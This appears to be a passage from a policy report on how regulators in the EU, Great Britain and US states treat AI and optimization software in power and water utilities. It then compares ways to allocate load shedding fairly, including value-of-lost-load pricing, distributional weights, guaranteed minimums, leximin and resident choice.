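In Europe, the safety-component test might not apply to a conventional dispatch program like ERCOT's, because the Commission's separate guidelines on the definition of AI exclude many traditional optimization methods. A dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning would count as AI, but it would probably not count as a safety component, because its main purpose would be to meet demand at the lowest cost and separate equipment would disconnect an overloaded line. The Commission classifies a demand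 forecaster used for "grid optimization" as not high-risk for a similar reason, since other systems handle the core safety functions.

A safety filter that blocks the dispatcher's dangerous actions would be much more likely to count as a safety component. Oddly, the filter could then face strict duties while the dispatcher faces none. SRD Rechtsanwälte point to a principle in the draft that might prevent this. Under it, authorities should assess interacting components as one system if together they materially influence a decision, so that a provider can't escape the rules by splitting up its product. A dispatcher sold with a built-in filter might therefore be high-risk as a whole.

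The European Commission classifies a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk, but not one that only analyzes traffic flow. Google's Green Light is probably closer to the second kind, because it recommends signal timings that engineers accept or reject. If it changed the lights itself, it would probably be classified as high-risk when used by any road authority that counts as a critical entity.

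| System | Likely classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional dispatch program | Not high-risk | Probably not AI under the Act |
| Learned dispatcher | Not high-risk | Optimizes cost, with separate safety equipment |
| Learned dispatcher with built-in safety filter | Possibly high-risk | The filter protects equipment directly |
| AI that sets traffic lights | High-risk | Directly affects road safety |
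| AI that recommends signal timings | Probably not high-risk | Engineers make the change |
| AI sensor that monitors water pressure | High-risk | Directly monitors for danger |
| AI that schedules water pumps for lowest cost | Probably not high-risk | Optimizes cost |

The last two rows describe the town with the hill. A learned gauge that reports the weak pressure would face strict duties, while the learned scheduler that causes it would probably face none. A broader reading of the second route might still not cover the scheduler, because that route depends on failure or malfunction and the town's first schedule involved neither.

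### What high-risk status adds

The Act requires more of the systems it covers than most sector law does. The version legislators adopted in 2024 requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and misuse. The technical file must also state what the system is designed to optimize for. An inspector would have to know this to find a need that the system omits or underweights, but the draft guidelines exclude most pure optimizers from the systems covered.

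The provider of a high-risk infrastructure system generally checks its own compliance before sale, without an outside examiner. Some organizations that use high-risk AI must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights, including which groups it is likely to affect, but the 2024 text exempts critical infrastructure from that assessment. A traffic-light provider might therefore carefully document the risk of collisions while nobody has to record how much longer pedestrians wait outside a care home.

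### Voluntary guidance in Great Britain

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has chosen guidance over new rules for AI. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)*, published in May 2026, Ofgem argues that prescriptive rules would have to anticipate every situation, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. It says companies should instead aim for four outcomes: safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability.

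| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licence conditions, such as treating consumers fairly | Binding on licensed companies |
| Data protection, equality, and health and safety law | Binding |
| AI guidance | Good practice |
| AI Reg Lab | Voluntary, and gives no approval |
| Technical sandbox for testing AI before live use | Proposed in the guidance |
| Work on AI assurance | Consultation |

Under the guidance, companies should explain why AI is better than an older technology for the job, work out how it could fail, and record the basis for its decisions. The new edition covers explanation in more detail and recommends, for instance, that users have a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong, biased or opaque. For software that controls equipment such as batteries, Ofgem warns that a badly timed shutdown could cause a chain of failures. It recommends safeguards around the AI and training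 for the people who have to step in.

Ofgem's guidance covers fairness more fully than most technical guidance does. Ofgem notes that people who are offline may be poorly represented in training data, so a tool meant to find vulnerable customers could miss them. It also says that AI in grid management can influence how energy reaches local areas, and tells companies to be open about the adjustments they make.

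But Ofgem's definition of AI leaves out older software. It contrasts AI with systems that people may be able to test and explain fully, which describes a conventional dispatch program well. Engineers could test and explain every line of the program for the town that was ten megawatts short, and it would still cut off customers if someone set the penalties that way. Only the licence conditions and general law would apply to it.

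In Ofgem's AI Reg Lab, companies discuss a real or hypothetical use of AI with independent experts. The July 2026 session concerned investment decisions, not real-time control. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants agreed that people should remain accountable and shouldn't base a major investment on a recommendation that nobody can explain or challenge. Ofgem does not adopt these views as its policy.

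Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, leads an independent review of AI in the electricity networks. Ofgem says the review shows both AI's potential and the need for clear accountability and proportionate assurance as its use grows. Assurance here means evidence that a system works as its owner claims. Ofgem planned to consult on assurance in summer 2026 and had received at least one detailed reply by August.

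### Inventories in New York

In the United States, the NERC and CISA documents on AI are advice. The New York Public Service Commission went further on September 17, 2026, with an order that covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. From the accounts of Utility Dive and The News International, each utility must report:

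- a complete inventory of its uses of AI
- how it uses each system, and what kind of model the system contains
- its policies, procedures and protocols for AI

The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November, with updates twice a year. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI. Its stated concerns include hallucinations, algorithmic bias, privacy, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittleness. Apart from bias, these are mostly ways for a tool to malfunction or for someone to attack or misuse it.

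An inventory is a sensible first step, but it may be incomplete. A 2024 policy has required New York's state agencies to report their own AI uses, but New York Focus found several high-profile programs missing from the published list. The commission would need to check utilities' reports against purchasing records or site visits to catch similar omissions.

The inventory also describes the type of model, but regulators can infer little about a model's effects from its type. The order would better help them find side effects if it also required utilities to state each tool's objective, its constraints and the equipment it can influence.

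Arizona has opened a broader inquiry. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) describes a case, begun in March, on using AI to deliver energy and water "more efficiently and reliably". The case covers daily plant operations and distribution systems, so it could include the kinds of software that affect people most directly. It starts with how utilities might adopt AI, whereas New York began by asking what AI they already use.

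### When does anyone have to report a harm?

Regulators learn about many harms from incident reports, but the reporting thresholds are high. US electric companies must tell the Energy Department if they shed 100 MW or more in an emergency, or if more than 50,000 customers lose service for at least an hour. At 1.8 kilowatts per home, the figure from Brattle's Texas survey, 100 MW is about 55,000 homes. Cutting power to one street of people on home oxygen would fall far below both thresholds.

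US drinking-water rules focus more on the danger to health than on the number of people affected. A utility must warn customers within 24 hours if a violation could make them ill quickly, even if the system serves only a few hundred people. Low water pressure requires a warning only if it is low enough to let contamination into the pipes.

Under the 2024 text of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to health, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They generally have 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. If a learned dispatcher is not classified as high-risk, its provider has no duty to report under this rule, even if one of the dispatcher's schedules contributed to a death. Sector law might still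 require the utility to report a blackout, but not to name the software.

### Checking whom a tool harms

Most of these checks would show whether a tool works, but few would show which people a working tool leaves worse off. The consultancy Frontier Economics' *Response to Ofgem's Call for Input on AI Assurance* (2026) proposes asking about this directly. It notes that an application can improve average results while worsening them for a small group, which may include vulnerable customers.

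For tools with serious consequences, Frontier Economics suggest that a company should be able to explain:

- what benefits it expects, for whom, and compared with what
- which other designs and safeguards it considered
- how the benefits and harms are distributed
- what evidence would lead it to intervene or reconsider

They also want companies to test what human review changes in practice, since a reviewer may lack the time, information or authority to disagree. To answer the third question about the town's pump schedule, someone would have to look at the hill separately. To answer the second, they would have to explain why they had rejected a schedule that cost $32 more a day and gave the hill proper pressure.

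The consultancy would presumably gain work from rules like these, and it opposes universal error rates or a new assurance regime before the evidence justifies one. Companies could also treat its list as another form to fill in without measuring anything. A regulator could reduce that risk by choosing a few districts itself and asking for their pressure, temperature or outage records from before and after companies started using the tool there.

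Regulators can also compare companies, which no single company can do. Suppose 14 utilities buy the same tool to decide which customers get a warning call before an outage, and at each utility it misses 40 people who use home oxygen. Each utility might treat its 40 cases as clerical errors. A regulator with records from all 14 would see that the same supplier's software missed 560 people with the same medical need.

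## Should human welfare be priced, protected by limits or decided by people?

A regulator who finds that a tool leaves one district worse off still has to decide whether the benefits elsewhere justify the harm. Many economists would put a monetary value on every harm and minimize the total. Some philosophers would guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare before optimizing the rest. Others would let the people affected, or the bodies they elect, choose among options that software has computed. The dispute is the same whether the software is a conventional optimizer or a learned one.

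### One shortage, three answers

Suppose two districts each need 200 MW, and the grid operator has to cut 100 MW for an hour. The value of lost load is $10,000 per megawatt-hour in district A and $4,000 in district B, which is poorer. If the operator cuts a megawatts in A and the rest in B, the total cost is:

10,000 · a + 4,000 · (100 − a) = 400,000 + 6,000 · a

Each megawatt of cuts moved from B to A therefore adds $6,000.

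| Rule | Cut in A | Cut in B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 0 MW | 100 MW | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Each district keeps at least 60% of its demand | 20 MW | 80 MW | $200,000 | $320,000 | $520,000 |
| Equal cuts | 50 MW | 50 MW | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |

If residents or their representatives decide, they can choose any row of the table or a split between them. Researchers call the extra cost of a fairer rule the *price of fairness*. Here it is 30% for the guarantee and 75% for equal cuts, and District A bears all of it. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) similarly points out that customers in well-served parts of a grid also bear the price of fairness.

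### The case for prices

What customers choose to pay for can show how much they need electricity, which planners can't see directly. *The Challenges of Incorporating Consumer Reliability Preferences* (2024) proposes letting retail customers opt out of some or all of the cost of keeping spare power plants available. They would weigh that cost against their own estimate of the harm from an outage, instead of a planner's generic value. A household with a good battery could save money by accepting more outages. Borenstein, Bushnell and Mansur (2023), in *The Economics of Electricity Reliability*, also expect that new technology may lead grids to rely more on economic incentives.

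Pricing is possible even though many customers don't respond to prices from hour to hour. *Reliability and competitive electricity markets* (Joskow and Tirole, 2007) derives the best prices and investments for a system that includes such customers and may have to ration them.

Minimizing the total also leaves the most money for compensation. Suppose the operator cuts only district B, which costs B's customers $400,000, and A's customers pay them $300,000. A then loses $300,000 instead of the $500,000 it would lose under equal cuts, and B loses $100,000 instead of $200,000, so both districts are better off. That is a strong argument, but only if somebody makes the payment. Dispatch software chooses whom to cut but doesn't handle payments, so without a separate compensation scheme B loses the full $400,000.

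### When money values follow income

B's lower value, like some of the Texas survey answers, may reflect income more than need. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, explains that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer person, so the same harm comes out as fewer dollars. His remedy is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a weight:

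weight = (median income / person's income)^ε

The exponent ε measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. Acland gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0, based on a recent analysis of many studies. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* assumes 1.0 but uses it for a different purpose, to compare present and future costs. The US budget office chose 1.4 in its 2023 guidance for federal agencies but withdrew that guidance in early 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

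Suppose households in A have the median income and households in B have half that. A's weight is then 1, so its lost load is still valued at $10,000.

| ε | Where the figure comes from | Weight for B | Weighted value of lost load in B | District that loses 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | HM Treasury | 2.0 | $8,000 | B |
| 1.2 | Low end of Acland's range | 2.3 | $9,190 | B |
| 1.4 | US guidance, 2023 | 2.6 | $10,560 | A |
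| 1.6 | Middle of Acland's range | 3.0 | $12,130 | A |
| 2.0 | High end of Acland's range | 4.0 | $16,000 | A |

The answer switches when ε is about 1.32, which is within the range Acland considers plausible. Either B loses all 100 MW, or A does at an unweighted cost of $1 million. Weights can correct a bias against poorer people, but they don't make the districts share the outage. The village in the reservoir example faced the same all-or-nothing result.

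Weights also become extreme at very low and very high incomes. Acland warns of a "tyranny of the poor", in which effects on everyone else hardly count. He keeps weights between 0.2 and 5, but admits that these thresholds are arbitrary. Much of A's $10,000 may also come from businesses, and the right weight would then depend on the incomes of their owners, workers and customers, some of whom may live in B.

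A simpler remedy is to use one value for everybody, as MISO does with its $10,000. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* objects that average values have no basis in theory and can force people to spend more on reducing risk than they would like. In the two districts, a single value of $7,000 would make every split cost $700,000, so the software's choice would depend on some minor factor, such as a small difference in the cost of delivering power.

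### The case for a guaranteed minimum

Every choice raises what the philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls the "obvious question" of what to do. In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), she argues that people should sometimes also ask the "tragic question" of whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Asking it can help them design a society in which they less often face choices where every option involves such wrongdoing.

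Her argument applies quite well to the shortage, though it isn't about power grids. Minimizing cost answers only the obvious question. Someone who also asked the tragic question might decide that leaving a person on home oxygen without power is wrong, even in the cheapest schedule, and so have a reason to buy batteries for such homes before the next shortage. Nussbaum (2014) adds that people who go without basic entitlements, such as health, suffer an injustice and not just a large cost. On that view, a payment from A might not make up for what happens in B.

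Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, also argues that a theory of justice needs a definite list of what to protect. A guarantee of 60% of a district's demand is a poor entry for such a list. When B loses 80 MW, the utility could meet that guarantee by leaving 40% of the district dark for the whole hour or by rotating the cuts among all its homes. A limit on how long any one home can be without power would be closer to what she has in mind, and a backup supply for every home with medical equipment would be closer still.

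### When limits conflict

The 60% guarantee can be met only if the operator has to cut 160 MW or less. If the shortage is 180 MW, only 220 MW remain, but the guarantee requires 240 MW, so a program that treats the guarantee as a hard constraint finds no solution.

One solution is a rule called *leximin*, which *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies to dividing scarce electricity among households. The software makes the worst-off household as well off as it can, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the larger shortage, this would leave each of the two districts with 55% of its demand. Leximin always gives an answer, but in the original 100 MW shortage it would impose equal cuts and cost $700,000. A utility could use the 60% guarantee whenever it can be met and leximin otherwise.

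Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, measured how often a fairness limit becomes impossible on a damaged grid. Their measure can be written as:

fairness = (S / Q − 1) / (√n − 1)

S is the sum of the cuts at all n locations, and Q is the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is 0 if one location takes the whole cut and 1 if all the cuts are equal. In the two-district example, the guarantee scores 0.51.

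They simulated a small grid with ten customer locations and 9,765 combinations of five broken lines. For each combination, the software looked for the smallest total power cut that met a required level of fairness.

| Required fairness | Scenarios with no solution | Largest increase in total cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 142% |
| 0.7 | 813 | 234% |
| 0.9 | 1,715 | 402% |
| 1 | 9,131 | Not reported |

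The last column covers only scenarios that had a solution at every level up to 0.9. These are worst-case increases, but they are very large. When lines are broken, the grid can't always deliver more power to the worst-hit location, so the software may have to cut power to customers it could have served in order to reach the required score. The measure also compares megawatts, so a village and a city that each lose 5 MW count as equally affected.

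Sundar and colleagues also tested priority weights, the usual way of protecting important customers. Doubling the weight on two locations reduced their share of the total cut from 16% to 10%, but moved the cuts to other locations and left the distribution about as unequal as before. Weights and a fairness limit worked better together. With required fairness set at 0.6, the two locations took only 2.5% of the total cut.

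### Fair power shutoffs for wildfire

*Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) applies a learned controller to wildfire shutoffs and cites evidence that these shutoffs disproportionately affect medically vulnerable people and low-income households. Shutting off different sets of lines can reduce fire risk by about the same amount while cutting power to different towns, so distributing shutoffs more fairly may add little fire risk.

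*Sharing the Load* (Kody, West and Molzahn, 2022) tested fairness rules for power shutoffs on a simulated grid set in southern California, Arizona and Nevada, using real demand and fire-risk forecasts for ten days in June 2021. Each day, a conventional optimizer chose which lines to turn off. One rule put a higher penalty on cutting power to places that had already lost it. Another reduced the gap between the places that had lost the most and the least power.

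| Rule | Share of demand cut | Wildfire risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 13.7% | 92.8% |
| Higher penalty where cuts have already happened | 14.7% | 92.5% |
| Smaller gap between most and least affected | 43.7% | 92.5% |

The first fairness rule spread the outages much more evenly while cutting one more percentage point of demand. The second tripled the cuts. Kody and colleagues think the optimizer narrowed the gap by cutting off places that didn't need to lose power, which made the outcome more equal without helping anyone. These results come from particular settings for each rule, and the second rule did better when the researchers gave total outages more weight. Still, a utility needs to test a fairness rule before relying on it.

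An optimizer that minimizes lost megawatts protects places that use a lot of electricity, which may be richer places with bigger homes. *Managing Wildfire Risk and Promoting Equity through Optimal Configuration of Networked Microgrids* (2023) therefore compares that objective with one that counts only customers' vulnerability and one that combines the two.

Choosing the vulnerable group is also difficult. The Biden administration's Justice40 initiative called for 40% of the benefits of certain federal investments to go to disadvantaged communities. Pollack, Piansky and colleagues (2024), in *Equitably Allocating Wildfire Resilience Investments for Power Grids*, put that rule into an optimizer that allocated $1 billion for burying power lines in a simulated Texas grid. Before any spending, Indigenous residents lost 2.52% of their electricity over five days of high fire risk, compared with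 1.22% for the average Texan.

The 40% rule didn't reduce outages for Indigenous residents. Pollack and colleagues suspect that a general index of disadvantage is too coarse, since it combines many kinds of hardship into one label for each census tract. About 40% of Texas tracts also counted as disadvantaged under the federal index, so a plan could come close to meeting the rule without favoring them. The optimizer did better for Indigenous residents when it minimized the largest percentage of power lost by any racial or ethnic group. An elected government had set the 40% target. Even when public bodies decide, a reasonable goal can fail when engineers turn it into a constraint, and nobody will know unless they check the results for each group.

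### Letting residents choose

An optimizer normally returns only the cheapest plan, but plans that cost slightly more can be very different and may be better in ways the model leaves out. People can compare many computed options before choosing one, as with multi-objective search for reservoirs. Blomquist's *Advice on Guidance* favors a related approach for government policy, in which analysts show total benefits and their distribution separately so that decision-makers can weigh both.

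In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) asked residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic town on Svalbard that has moved from coal to diesel, to choose an energy system for the town. The researchers computed 56,050 workable systems, costing up to 125% more than the cheapest. In March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, used sliders to set investment in wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The screen showed how each choice affected prices, emissions, land use and other measures, and the sliders allowed only systems that could supply the town.

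Residents rarely chose the cheapest system. The median choice cost 91% more, and most people put considerable money into solar power and hydrogen, which the cheapest system left out. When asked afterward what they had prioritized, 69% named emissions, 49% the system's vulnerability and 47% the price of electricity. On average, people who prioritized a measure got a better result on it, except for the price of heat. This suggests most of them understood the tool well enough to use it.

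They seem to have understood the cost less well. When the researchers asked them directly how much extra they would accept, the median answer was 15%. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that some residents didn't expect to pay, because the Norwegian government already subsidizes the town heavily. Most people also spent only 5 to 20 minutes with the tool, and as far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet. Showing a monthly bill on the screen might have brought the two figures closer.

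The researchers and officials had also made important choices before residents used the sliders. National climate targets ruled out coal, though some residents asked for it. The researchers chose the weights in the vulnerability score, giving imports 50% and dependence on weather 20%. The score would have misled a resident who worried more about a week without wind than about a late fuel ship. Public participation therefore works better if people can also question the measures and the list of options, though this takes longer than 20 minutes.

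### Agreeing on rules before an emergency

Nobody can consult the public during a sudden shortage. Borenstein and colleagues warn that an imbalance between supply and demand is likely to cause cascading outages. In Texas in 2021, operators had only minutes to act.

People can agree on a rule in advance and let software apply it. *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018) compares calendars of planned outages. In its simulation, giving every zone an equal turn cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the 360,210 units of the cheapest calendar. A city council could spend months debating whether equal turns are worth the extra cost without delaying any dispatch decision, and residents would know when to expect their outages.

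In 2026, US authorities were making decisions of this kind about data centers. The grid operator PJM wanted new data centers of 50 MW or more to lose power first in a shortage unless they brought their own generation (Tom's Hardware, *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*). In October, federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centers bear more of a shortage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency*). The same month, a US emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large customers to backup power if necessary (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Such an order protects households from blackouts, but people who live near the backup generators also have a stake in it.

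People can't foresee every emergency when they agree to a rule in advance. Xcel's Colorado customers had accepted the terms of their thermostat program, but the first lockout still surprised them. Such a rule should therefore have an expiry date or a required review after each use.

Public bodies can also combine the approaches. For the two districts, an elected council could set the 60% guarantee and a fallback for worse shortages, and the software could minimize cost within those limits. The council would still have to choose between ordinary and weighted dollars. Ordinary dollars lead to cuts of 80 MW for B and 20 MW for A, while weighted dollars with ε at 1.6 reverse those amounts.

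### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Economists estimate ε from people's decisions about insurance and saving, and better data could narrow the range. Researchers could use medical records and room temperatures to estimate how much harm an hour without power does in B. Engineers can simulate how often a guarantee would fail.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Acland and Greenberg, in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, distinguish "utility weights" from "equity weights". Utility weights correct for a dollar meaning more to a poorer person, so evidence can largely determine them once people agree that the aim is to add up welfare. Equity weights let decision-makers give disadvantaged people's welfare extra importance, and surveys of insurance purchases can't show how much extra is right. Banzhaf, in *Distribution and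 Disputation*, similarly describes cost-benefit analysis as walking a fine line between science and political judgment.

People can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by supposing everyone agrees that the 60% guarantee costs A $200,000 and saves B $80,000, with both sums already adjusted for income. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare will still oppose the guarantee, and someone who thinks B's residents are entitled to a minimum will still support it. An engineer who types 60% into the software, or leaves the field blank, takes a side in that dispute. The utility should therefore record who chose the number and on what authority.
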